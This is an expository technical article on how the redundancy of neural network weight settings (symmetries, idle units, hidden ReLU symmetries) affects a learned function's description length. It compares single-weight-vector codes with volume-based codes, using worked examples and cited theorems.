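# Degeneracy of the parameter-function map as a measure of a learned function's description length

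## Weights, functions and code lengths

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training chooses the weights, which determine the function the network computes from inputs to outputs. Many different weight settings usually compute the same function. This redundancy, or degeneracy, matters when measuring how much information a trained network contains. Statisticians have a long tradition of measuring a model's complexity by the number of bits needed to describe it, because a model that fits the data and has a short description has probably found a real regularity. The obvious description of a network is a list of its weights, but that list specifies more than the function, because it also records which of the many equivalent settings training reached. Counting the equivalent settings and converting the count into bits gives a second, smaller measure.

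### The parameter-function map and its fibres

*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. The map sends a weight vector $w$, which is a complete list of the network's weights, to a function $f_w$. The fibre of a function $f$ is the set of all weight vectors that the map sends to exactly $f$.

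*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the same set a "neutral space", a term from evolutionary biology, where many genotypes produce the same phenotype. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) calls it a "functional equivalence class".

Degeneracy favours some functions over others because fibres differ greatly in size. If they were all the same size, it would shorten every function's description by the same amount. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) is about networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The set of weight vectors that compute the same function is high-dimensional in some regions of these networks' weight space and has fewer dimensions in others.

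We can compare fibres using a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights fixed before training. It is often the distribution used to initialize the network. The prior mass of a function $f$, written $P(f)$, is the probability that weights drawn from the prior compute $f$. When the weights can take only finitely many values and the prior gives every setting equal probability, $P(f)$ is the fraction of settings that lie in the fibre of $f$.

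Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated prior masses by sampling up to ten billion random weight vectors and counting how often each function appeared. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes-or-no output, so each function was a list of 128 output bits and there were $2^{128}$ possible functions. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can reveal, and a fitted curve gave a full range of about 39 orders of magnitude.

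### From probabilities to bits

A code assigns each message a string of zeros and ones, called its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can always tell where one ends. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives the example of three messages with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. Half of all long binary strings begin with 0, a quarter with 10 and a quarter with 11. In general, a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of all long strings begin with a given codeword of length $\ell$. No string can begin with two different codewords of a prefix code, so these fractions add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

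Conversely, for any probabilities that add up to at most 1, there is a prefix code that gives a message of probability $p$ a codeword of $-\log_2 p$ bits, rounded up. Halving the probability adds one bit. Rounding adds less than one bit to a whole transmission, however long, so Grünwald ignores it and allows code lengths such as 2.17 bits. The examples below follow that convention.

A two-part code applies this to learning. A sender transmits data by first sending a model, then the data encoded with the model's help. If the model gives the data high probability, the second part is short. The best model is the one with the smallest total length, so a more elaborate model has to save more bits on the data than its longer description adds. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain that sender and receiver must agree beforehand on a countable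 set of hypotheses (for a network, weight vectors at some finite precision), the map from hypotheses to functions, and a prior over the hypotheses. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts.

The second part of the message depends on the weights only through the function they compute. Two weight vectors in the same fibre make the same predictions, so they encode the data in the same number of bits. Any disagreement about how to treat degeneracy is therefore about the first part.

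### One weight vector against the whole fibre

Fix a grid of allowed weight values and a prior $\pi$ over the settings on that grid. Sending one particular weight vector $w$ costs $-\log_2 \pi(w)$ bits, its single-vector code length under this prior. Sending only the function costs $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits, its volume code length. The second number can never exceed the first for any $w$ in the fibre, because the prior mass is a sum to which $w$ itself contributes:

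$$P(f) = \sum_{w' \,:\, f_{w'} = f} \pi(w') \;\ge\; \pi(w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log_2 P(f) \;\le\; -\log_2 \pi(w).$$

Shaw and colleagues use this step in a proof about the shortest hypothesis for a function. The step is that a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as its largest term. The two lengths are equal only when $w$ has all of the fibre's probability. Under a uniform prior, the gap between them is exactly $\log_2$ of the number of settings in the fibre.

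A version for averages uses entropy, the average number of bits per message under the best possible code. Yang and colleagues note that the entropy of a learned encoder (the part of a network that turns inputs into internal representations) is at most the entropy of the weights that determine it, which is at most the expected length of any prefix code for those weights.

The inequality compares code lengths under the same prior, so it can fail if the sender chooses a different prior for individual weight vectors. A code for functions also requires the sender and receiver to compute $P(f)$, a sum over a fibre that nobody can list for a network of realistic size. Bits-back coding can avoid this listing by transmitting a weight vector and then recovering some of the bits used to send it.

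### The smallest example

Suppose the network computes $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$, where the weights $a$ and $b$ each take a value in $\{-1, 0, 1\}$. There are nine weight settings but only three functions. With a uniform prior, each setting has probability 1/9, so it takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits to specify one.

| Function | Settings $(a, b)$ in the fibre | $P(f)$ | Volume code length | Saving over one vector |
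|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2/9 | 2.17 bits | 1 bit |
| $-x$ | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2/9 | 2.17 bits | 1 bit |
| $0$ | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 5/9 | 0.85 bits | 2.32 bits |

A symmetry saves one bit when describing the function $x$ or $-x$. Flipping the signs of both weights doesn't change their product, so each setting of non-zero weights has one partner that gives the same function, and the sender doesn't need to specify which of the two was used.

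The zero function has a larger fibre, of five settings, for a different reason. When $a$ is zero, $b$ has no effect on the output and may take any of its three values, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. This gives three settings plus three, minus one because (0, 0) is counted twice. Sign flips alone could not explain a fibre of five, since they only group settings in pairs.

The difference grows on a finer grid. If each weight can take any whole-number value from −127 to 127, specifying one weight vector takes 15.99 bits. The function $x$ still has only two settings, so it still takes one bit fewer. The zero function has 509 settings out of 65,025 and takes 7.00 bits, which is 8.99 fewer, because a weight that no longer affects the function doesn't need to be specified.

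The same effect is greater in larger networks. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) considers a network whose weights each take one of $Q$ values, including zero, and a target function that a narrower network could also compute. If the outgoing weights of every surplus unit in the wide network are zero, the incoming weights of those units can take any values without changing the function. Suppose the network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no bias terms, and $Q = 16$, so that each weight takes 4 bits to specify. A single weight vector then takes 4,400 bits. If five hidden units are enough to compute the function, its volume code length is at most 600 bits by the paper's argument. Real architectures have other symmetries, such as reordering the hidden units, that shorten the code further.

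A function's code length depends on the prior over weights as much as on the number of settings that produce the function. Suppose the prior on the nine settings puts probability 1/3 on each of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and none on the other six. Each fibre then contains one setting with nonzero probability, so the single-vector and volume code lengths are both 1.58 bits for all three functions. The volume code length is now shorter for $x$ and longer for zero than it was under the uniform prior. The uniform prior over weights made some functions more probable than others, and the new prior removes that difference.

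### Exact and approximate equivalence

Theory treats the weights of real networks as continuous, and the exact fibre often can't be used for counting in that case. If $a$ and $b$ can be any real numbers between −1 and 1, the fibre of the zero function consists of the two lines $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, which have no area. Under a uniform prior, the zero function therefore has probability zero and an infinite volume code length, and so does every other function the network can compute. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, encounter this problem when they extend the counting argument of Buzaglo and colleagues to continuous weights, because the equivalent settings that the argument counts generally have zero probability.

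The remedy is a tolerance, a limit on how far the network's behaviour or its loss (its error score) may differ between two weight settings that still count as equivalent. If the slope $ab$ may deviate from its target by 0.01, the settings equivalent to the zero function fill a cross-shaped region along the two axes with 5.6 percent of the prior mass, or 4.16 bits. The function $x/2$ gets 0.69 percent, or 7.17 bits. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 raises the code lengths to 6.98 and 10.49 bits. The zero function still has the shorter code, and it needs fewer extra bits for the added precision, 2.8 against 3.3. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works out the same cross-shaped region for the loss $a^2b^2$ and finds that its area shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens than the number of weights would suggest.

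Continuous weights do not always require a tolerance. Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiment used a finite set of inputs and a binary output, so small changes to the weights often left every output unchanged, and exact fibres, the sets of weights that compute exactly the same function, had positive prior mass.

Given a tolerance, one can consider all equivalent weights or only those near the vector that training found. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider only the nearby weights. Their region contains every point that a straight line connects to the trained vector and along which the cost stays within the tolerance. The prior mass of this region is the local volume. For $x/2$, the settings with two positive weights and those with two negative weights form separate strips, so the local volume is at most half the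 total, which loses the bit that the sign symmetry saved.

The literature uses "basin volume" for several of these quantities. In a footnote, Scherlis and Belrose reserve "basin" for the whole region from which training flows towards low loss, and they criticize an earlier definition for leaving the word "neighborhood" undefined. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they use "basin volume" for their own neighbourhoods. Valle Pérez and colleagues use $P(f)$ for the mass of an exact fibre, and they expect it to vary with what other researchers call "basin volume".

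### The question and four answers

A learned function can be described by the negative logarithm of the volume of equivalent weights or by the code length of any one weight vector. Under a shared prior on a fixed grid, we can calculate which code is shorter, but this does not determine which describes the function better. Researchers have given four different answers to that question.

On the first view, a function's description length is the length of the shortest code for a single weight vector that computes it, which is how Shaw and colleagues define the term for two-part codes. On the second, it depends on the total prior probability of the equivalent weights, so Scherlis and Belrose use minus the logarithm of local volume to measure a network's information content. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) develop the third view in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, where they measure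 complexity by the learning coefficient, the exponent that describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The fourth view holds that the quantity that matters is the function's Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer, and that a description length tied to one architecture and one prior is at best an upper bound on $K(f)$, up to an additive constant.

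## Counting the weight settings that compute one function

Some of the weight settings in a function's fibre exist because the architecture allows certain changes to any weight setting, such as reordering the hidden units, without changing the function. Others exist because the function can be computed with some units idle, and the weights of those units can take many values. Reordering shortens the volume code by the same number of bits for nearly every function, whereas idle units shorten it far more for some functions than for others.

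### Symmetries at every weight setting

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace the common symmetries to individual components of an architecture.

Permutation is the simplest symmetry. In a layer of $h$ hidden units, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights gives a different weight vector that computes the same function, because the next layer adds up the same contributions. The units have $h!$ possible orders, so permutation multiplies the number of settings by $h!$ and saves $\log_2 h!$ bits, or about 296 bits for 64 units. The count is exact only when all the units differ, since swapping two identical units gives back the same weight vector.

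This saving is small compared with the number of bits needed for the weights themselves. Stirling's approximation gives $\log_2 h! \approx h(\log_2 h - 1.44)$, so a layer of 4,096 units saves about 10.6 bits per unit. If each unit has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights at 16 bits each, its weights take 131,072 bits.

Other symmetries depend on the activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. For example, tanh satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so negating a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the network's function unchanged. Each of the $h$ units in a layer can be negated in this way independently, which gives $2^h$ equivalent settings and saves $h$ bits. Including permutations, a layer of 64 tanh units has $2^{64} \cdot 64!$ equivalent settings, which saves about 360 bits.

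ReLU units satisfy $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$ for any positive $c$, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and its outgoing weights by $1/c$ preserves the function. Each unit therefore contributes a continuous, infinitely long curve of equivalent settings, so the curve's volume depends on the prior. On a finite grid, most values of $c$ move the weights off the grid. Binary floating-point numbers allow exact rescaling by powers of two, but an eight-bit exponent allows at most about 254 such rescalings, or 8 bits, per unit.

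Larger families arise when two weight matrices are applied in succession with no non-linear step between them. The result depends only on the product $W_2 W_1$, which equals $(W_2 g^{-1})(g W_1)$ for every invertible matrix $g$. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, contain such a pair in each attention head. The head scores how strongly one position in a text draws on another by multiplying the first position's "query" vector by the second's "key" vector. Zhao and colleagues show that replacing the query weights $W^Q$ by $W^Q g^{-1}$ and the key weights $W^K$ by $W^K g^{\top}$ leaves every score unchanged. If queries and keys each have 64 entries, $g$ has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ free entries, so each head's weights can move in that many independent directions without effect.

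Rotations are the matrices $g$ that preserve the length of every vector, excluding those that produce mirror images. They remain symmetries even when the step between two matrices rescales each vector by an amount that depends only on its length, as some activations do. The same is true in a transformer variant whose normalization step only divides each vector by its length. Rotating the vectors that pass between layers, and adjusting every matrix that produces them or takes them as input, preserves the function. In $d$ dimensions there are $d(d-1)/2$ independent directions of rotation.

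### Idle units and inputs that never vary

A unit is dead if it has no effect on the output. In the counting argument of Buzaglo and colleagues, the surplus units are dead because their outgoing weights are zero. The incoming weights and bias of a dead unit can take any value without changing the function, which saves $(n+1)b$ bits for a unit with $n$ inputs and $b$ bits per parameter.

If a unit's incoming weights are zero instead, it produces the same value for every input. Its bias and outgoing weights can then vary as long as the biases in the next layer compensate. When two units have the same incoming weights and bias, their outgoing weights to each unit in the next layer can vary as long as their sum stays the same. In a tanh network, if the incoming weights and bias of one unit are the negatives of the other's, the outgoing weights can vary as long as their difference stays the same.

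The number of parameters each of these frees depends on the network's shape. For a surplus unit with 1,000 inputs and one output, setting the outgoing weight to zero frees 1,001 parameters, setting the incoming weights to zero frees two, and making the unit a duplicate frees one.

Inputs that never vary also create equivalent settings. If a pixel is black (zero) in every image the network will receive, the weights leading out of it have no effect, so a first layer of $h$ units has $h$ free weights. If the pixel is fixed at some other value, changing a unit's bias can offset a change in its weight from that pixel. These changes preserve the output only on images where the pixel keeps its fixed value, so the number of equivalent settings depends on which inputs the function is taken to cover. Zhao and colleagues classify symmetries partly by the range of data on which they hold.

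### Theorems for tanh networks

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that permutations and sign flips are usually the only equivalences. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, by Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, restates the theorem for networks with one input and one output. A weight setting is reducible if it meets any of four conditions:

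- a unit has an outgoing weight of zero;
- a unit has an incoming weight of zero;
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias;
- two units have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

Two irreducible settings compute the same function exactly when swapping and negating units turns one into the other. An irreducible setting therefore belongs to a fibre of $2^h \cdot h!$ points. Sussmann also proved that a setting is reducible exactly when a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function. Věra Kůrková and Paul Kainen, among others, extended the result to a broader class of activation functions in 1994, and Charles Fefferman extended it to several hidden layers.

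These theorems exclude reducible settings, which have zero volume when the weights are continuous. Farrugia-Roberts argues that they may matter anyway, because training does not pick weights at random and a solution with fewer working units is a natural outcome. Counting with a tolerance gives another reason to include them, because settings close to a reducible one have positive volume.

Farrugia-Roberts describes the whole fibre of a reducible setting with an algorithm that simplifies the weights. The algorithm removes redundant units one at a time, moving any contribution they make to another unit or to the output bias. It then flips signs until every remaining incoming weight is positive, and sorts the units. Two settings compute the same function exactly when the algorithm reduces them to the same result, so running its steps backwards generates every equivalent setting.

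The fibre of an irreducible setting consists of isolated points, whereas the fibre of a reducible setting is a single connected set, because a blank unit, one whose weights are all zero, can gradually take over another unit's role. If unit 1 is in use and unit 2 is blank, unit 2's incoming weight and bias can be changed gradually to match unit 1's, which has no effect while unit 2's outgoing weight is zero. The outgoing weight can then be shifted from unit 1 to unit 2 with the sum held fixed, after which unit 1 can be made blank. Repeating these steps reorders the units without changing the function at any point. If half the units are enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two equivalent settings.

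Local volume counts an equivalent weight setting only if the straight line to it from the trained weights stays within the set of equivalent settings. It can therefore miss some equivalent settings even when the whole set is connected.

### Functional dimension in ReLU networks

Because of rescaling, a ReLU fibre always contains continuous curves and therefore infinitely many points, so we measure its size by counting independent directions instead. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* defines the functional dimension of a weight setting as the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. For any finite set of inputs, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights form a matrix. The functional dimension is the largest rank this matrix can have for any choice of inputs. Near a typical setting, the dimension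 of the fibre is the number of weights minus the functional dimension.

The paper's main example is a network with seven weights, where $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$:

$$x \mapsto \sigma\big(e\,\sigma(ax+b) + k\,\sigma(cx+d) + g\big).$$

If $d$ is negative and the other six weights are positive, the graph is flat, then bends upwards at two points. Five numbers describe it: the positions of the two bends, two slopes and one height. The other two dimensions of weight space correspond to rescaling the two hidden units. If $c$ and $k$ are positive and the other five weights are negative, the hidden unit with weights $a$ and $b$ only lowers a sum that is already negative, which the final ReLU sets to zero. The function is zero up to a single bend and a straight line after it. Two numbers describe this graph, so the fibre has five dimensions.

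Under a smooth prior, the volume of the region around a typical setting where every output stays within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ raised to the functional dimension. Halving the tolerance therefore adds about as many bits to the code as the functional dimension, which is five at the first of these settings and two at the other. This rule fails where parts of a fibre cross, as they do for the zero function of $a \cdot b \cdot x$. The learning coefficient covers those cases.

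Because of rescaling, the functional dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. A setting with a lower functional dimension has equivalences beyond permutation and rescaling. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call these hidden symmetries and describe four ways they arise.

- A unit may never activate. Units after the first hidden layer receive only non-negative inputs, so a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative always outputs zero, and small changes to them have no effect.
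- Two units in consecutive layers may never be active for the same input, which leaves the weight between them free.
- A later unit may output zero over a whole region of inputs and so erase whatever earlier units computed there.
- The outputs of a layer may all lie in a flat subspace, in which case the next layer's weights can vary in directions that make no difference on that subspace. Inputs that never vary are the same phenomenon at the first layer.

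How often this happens depends on the architecture. Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of 5,000 randomly initialized networks for each of several architectures, with every hidden layer as wide as the input. Among networks with three hidden layers, 25 percent reached the maximum at width 5, 48 percent at width 10 and 66 percent at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares were 1, 3 and 5 percent. When the input stayed at five dimensions and only the hidden layers grew wider, the share fell slightly. The estimates can be too low but not too high, because a finite sample of inputs may miss a direction in which the function changes.

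Units that are certain never to activate probably explain little of this. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* gives a lower bound on their frequency when the prior is symmetric around zero. A unit with $n$ inputs from a previous hidden layer has all its weights and its bias negative, and so never activates, with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. The chance of at least one such unit is about 5 percent for ten layers of ten units and below 0.02 percent for twenty layers of twenty. In some architectures, the measured dimensions clustered at intervals of about one layer width. A dead unit lowers the functional dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never active together lowers it by one. Neither matches that spacing, so Grigsby and colleagues suspect the remaining two mechanisms.

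### When permutation and rescaling are the only equivalences

In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) constructed a weight setting with no hidden symmetries for every ReLU architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output, so no hidden symmetry preserves the function at every setting of those architectures. Grigsby and colleagues later argued that when every layer is at least as wide as the input, settings without hidden symmetries fill a positive share of weight space.

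Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, found a gap in that argument. The problem comes from the identity

$$\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z.$$

Reversing a ReLU unit, so that it is active on the opposite side of its bend, changes the function only by a linear term. If several units reverse at once and their linear terms cancel, the function stays the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) has a simple case, a tent-shaped function that rises from zero at $x = -1$ to one at $x = 0$ and falls back to zero at $x = 1$. Three units compute it in two ways:

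$$\sigma(x+1) - 2\sigma(x) + \sigma(x-1) \;=\; \sigma(-x-1) - 2\sigma(-x) + \sigma(-x+1).$$

The difference between the two sides is $(x+1) - 2x + (x-1)$, which is zero. The tent has three bends and each unit can produce only one, so both networks need all their units. But no combination of permutation and positive rescaling turns one network into the other.

Ramakrishnan gives a similar network with two inputs that satisfies all the conditions of the lemma Grigsby and colleagues relied on, but has an equivalent that the lemma rules out. Ramakrishnan also proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of equivalence besides permutation, rescaling, and dead, constant and duplicate units. The settings at which permutation and rescaling are the only equivalences are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any setting. The cancellation also shortens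 the description only slightly. It gives the tent one extra family of settings of the same size, which saves one bit.

Grigsby and colleagues' conclusion holds despite the gap in their proof. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove the conclusion for every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures has an open region of weight space where permutation and rescaling are the only equivalences, and each reaches the maximum functional dimension.

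The same paper shows that Sussmann's result for tanh networks with one hidden layer does not extend to deep ReLU networks. In the tanh case, a weight setting has equivalents beyond permutations and sign flips only if the network has a surplus unit. Grillo and Montúfar construct a region of ReLU settings that have continuous families of extra equivalents, even though no smaller network of the same depth could compute the same function. Counting surplus units can therefore underestimate the size of a fibre.

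*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) explains some of this extra freedom. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only non-negative inputs, so if its weights and bias are also non-negative, its ReLU changes nothing and the unit is linear. When another unit in the same layer reverses, linear units can absorb the leftover linear term. Because their weights can be adjusted to do this, the reversal works across whole regions of weight space, whereas the tent needed an exact coincidence among its weights. For a class of networks with two hidden layers, the paper describes the complete fibre of every typical setting and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two settings compute the same function.

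They also construct networks that have hidden symmetries even though no pair of consecutive layers has any. An exact count therefore can't be done layer by layer, and nobody has a general description of the fibre for deeper networks. The formulas for idle units and permutations still give a lower bound on the number of equivalent settings, and hence an upper bound on the volume code length.

### Which degeneracy can rank functions

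Suppose an architecture has $N$ symmetries that act on every setting, and that each one moves a setting to a different place. The fibre of a function $f$ then consists of $k(f)$ groups of $N$ settings each. If a single weight vector takes $B$ bits under a uniform prior, the volume code length is

$$-\log_2 P(f) = B - \log_2 N - \log_2 k(f).$$

The term $\log_2 N$ is the same for every function, so it cancels when we compare two functions, and only $k(f)$ can make one simpler than the other. The cancellation is approximate because a few settings, such as those with identical units, have fewer than $N$ distinct copies.

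*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) derives a complexity measure for deep networks from this kind of redundancy, because the networks' functions may be less complex than one would expect from their weights. To the extent that such a measure relies on symmetries shared by all weight settings, it can compare architectures but cannot rank the functions that one architecture computes.

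For example, suppose a network has eight hidden units, each with 16 bits of incoming weight and 8 bits of outgoing weight, so one weight vector takes $8 \times 24 = 192$ bits. If a function needs two different units, they can be placed in $8!/6! = 56$ ways. The other six units can be idle, with outgoing weights of zero and any incoming weights, which allows $(2^{16})^6 = 2^{96}$ combinations. The fibre therefore has at least $56 \cdot 2^{96} \approx 2^{101.8}$ settings, and the volume code length is at most $192 - 101.8 = 90.2$ bits. Of the 101.8 bits saved, 96 come from the idle units' incoming weights and 5.8 from the placement of the two active units.

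The same calculation works for functions that need more units or fewer, provided that the units in use all differ:

| Units needed | Bits saved by idle units | Bits saved by choice of places | Volume code length, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 15.3 | 176.7 |
| 6 | 32 | 14.3 | 145.7 |
| 4 | 64 | 10.7 | 117.3 |
| 2 | 96 | 5.8 | 90.2 |
| 0 | 128 | 0 | 64.0 |

Permutations contribute more bits for functions that need more units only because the table counts the settings produced by swapping idle units under free incoming weights. If we count all $8!$ orders as permutations instead, they contribute 15.3 bits in every row, and the idle units' share for the two-unit function falls to 86.5 bits. This is exactly the difference in code length between that function and one that needs all eight units.

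Other weight settings that compute the two-unit function add little to the total. A surplus unit could have incoming weights of zero and any outgoing weights, or it could copy a working unit and take over part of its outgoing weight. Two surplus units could also cancel each other. Each of these options fixes 16 bits of incoming weight and frees at most 8 bits of outgoing weight, and together they shorten the code by less than 0.2 bits. They would matter more in a network with few incoming and many outgoing weights per unit.

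Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, reach a similar conclusion for continuous weights without using volume. They point out that measures of an architecture's capacity stay fixed when the target function changes, although the set of weights that solve the problem can change a great deal. They instead slice through weight space with a random flat surface, and define a problem's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions the surface needs to hit a solution with probability one. For example, if a linear model has $D$ weights and must fit one data point, its solutions form a flat set of $D-1$ dimensions. A random line almost always crosses that set, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 however large $D$ is.

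When a solution set consists of several flat pieces, its intrinsic dimension is that of the largest piece. Adding permuted copies of a piece therefore does not change the measure, whereas a free weight that adds a dimension to the largest piece lowers the measure by one. One limitation is that every bounded solution set gets the maximum value, regardless of its size. The measure is also hard to calculate for deep ReLU networks. Araya and colleagues obtain only an upper bound for these networks, because a lower bound would require an explicit description of all the weight settings that solve the problem.

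## The view that one weight vector's shortest code is the description length

The first of the four views takes a function's description length to be the size of the smallest file that one setting of the network's weights can be compressed into. Compressing a setting and measuring the file is feasible, but nobody knows how to count the equivalent settings of a deep network exactly.

A compressed weight file and its decoder together form a program that computes the function, so the file's size is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, up to a constant for the decoder. A better compressor can only tighten the bound. Researchers have to estimate a volume in a space of millions of dimensions, and the estimate may be too high or too low, so it doesn't guarantee a bound.

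A short code for one vector is also enough to prove that a network generalizes. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, define a network's description length as roughly the shortest compressed length of its parameters, under a scheme that replaces a repeated string of bits with one copy and a count. They prove that if a short program generated the training labels, the network with the shortest description among those that fit every example probably predicts new examples well. If the examples are $n$ random numbers between 1 and $N$, each labelled prime or not prime, this network's error rate is probably at most of order $(\ln N)/n$. The proof works because few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large sample by luck. The theorem holds for every network that ties for the shortest description, but it does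 not show that ordinary training finds any of them.

### From trained weights to a short file

*Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) summarizes the three steps of Deep Compression, the standard procedure for compressing trained weights. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Quantization groups the remaining weights into clusters and gives every weight in a cluster the same value. Entropy coding then gives frequent values shorter codewords than rare ones. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting file as a list of the positions of the non-zero weights, a codebook of shared values, and an index into the codebook for each non-zero weight.

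Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, use a random subspace instead of pruning. They fix the network's initial weights and a random matrix, and train only $d$ numbers, which the matrix converts into changes to all the weights. If these numbers take $L$ different values with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_L$, the file needs at most

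$$\lceil d\,H(p) \rceil + L\,(16 + \lceil \log_2 d \rceil) + 2 \ \text{bits}.$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the $d$ numbers, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the frequencies. The second is the number of bits in the codebook, with 16 for each value and $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ for its frequency. For example, suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the numbers take four values, one with a frequency of 70 percent and the others with 10 percent each. The entropy is 1.36 bits, and the file takes 1,463 bits instead of 16,000.

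Lotfi and colleagues used the file size and the training error to derive high-probability upper limits on the error rate for new images. The limit was 11.6 percent for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 58.2 percent for CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and 93.5 percent for the thousand categories of ImageNet. Random guessing would give 90, 90 and 99.9 percent, so the limits are informative, though only barely for ImageNet.

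### Complexity during grokking

Compressed size can also track how a network changes during training. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues used it in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) to study grokking, a network's late switch from memorizing its training examples to generalizing. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each operation has 12,769 possible equations. The training set included 20 percent of them for addition and multiplication, and 30 percent for subtraction and division.

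Compressing the raw weights with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, gave an almost flat line throughout training. The weights contain a great deal of random detail from initialization and training, and this detail took up most of the file. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified the weights first:

1. They decomposed each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row, and kept only the largest. Keeping $k$ terms of an $m \times n$ matrix takes $k(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$, so for a $128 \times 512$ matrix this saves space only if $k$ is at most 102.
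2. They rounded the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. They accepted the result only if the training loss changed by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and compressed it with bzip2.

An automated search chose the cutoff and rounding step that gave the smallest file, and the resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression. In networks trained with regularization, which discourages complex weights, the file grew as the network memorized its examples and shrank as it began to generalize. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their files stayed large. The same rise and fall appeared at several tolerances. The main results used $\varepsilon = 1$, a loose tolerance, since guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of only about 4.7.

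These curves show an upper bound on complexity. The small final files prove that the final network has a short description, but the memorizing network may also have one that the compressor missed. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, the files were about twice as large. The rise and fall then disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks regularized only by weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The main regularization method also penalized matrices that need many terms, which this compressor handles badly, so it was partly responsible for the small final files. None of the files was small enough to give a useful limit on test error.

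The message in this experiment contains the weights with the shortest code that the search could find within the tolerance, not the trained weights. The single-vector view therefore already uses degeneracy, but it counts only the most probable weight vector within the tolerance, whereas the volume view adds up the probabilities of all the weight vectors within it.

### The cost of an arbitrary choice

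The main objection to the single-vector view is that even the vector with the shortest code may be one of many that would work equally well, and the sender uses bits to specify which one it is. He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, point out that existing methods of compressing weights waste bits in this way.

One possible defence is that the sender cannot avoid wasting these bits in practice. Bits-back coding recovers them by using the free choice to carry other data, and *Minimal Random Code Learning* questions what that data could be when the sender only wants to store a network. A method by He and colleagues stores a transformer block by block, so that the free choice in each block carries data the file already contains. This made the files 3 to 5 percent smaller for language models with rotational symmetries introduced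 by SliceGPT, a pruning method.

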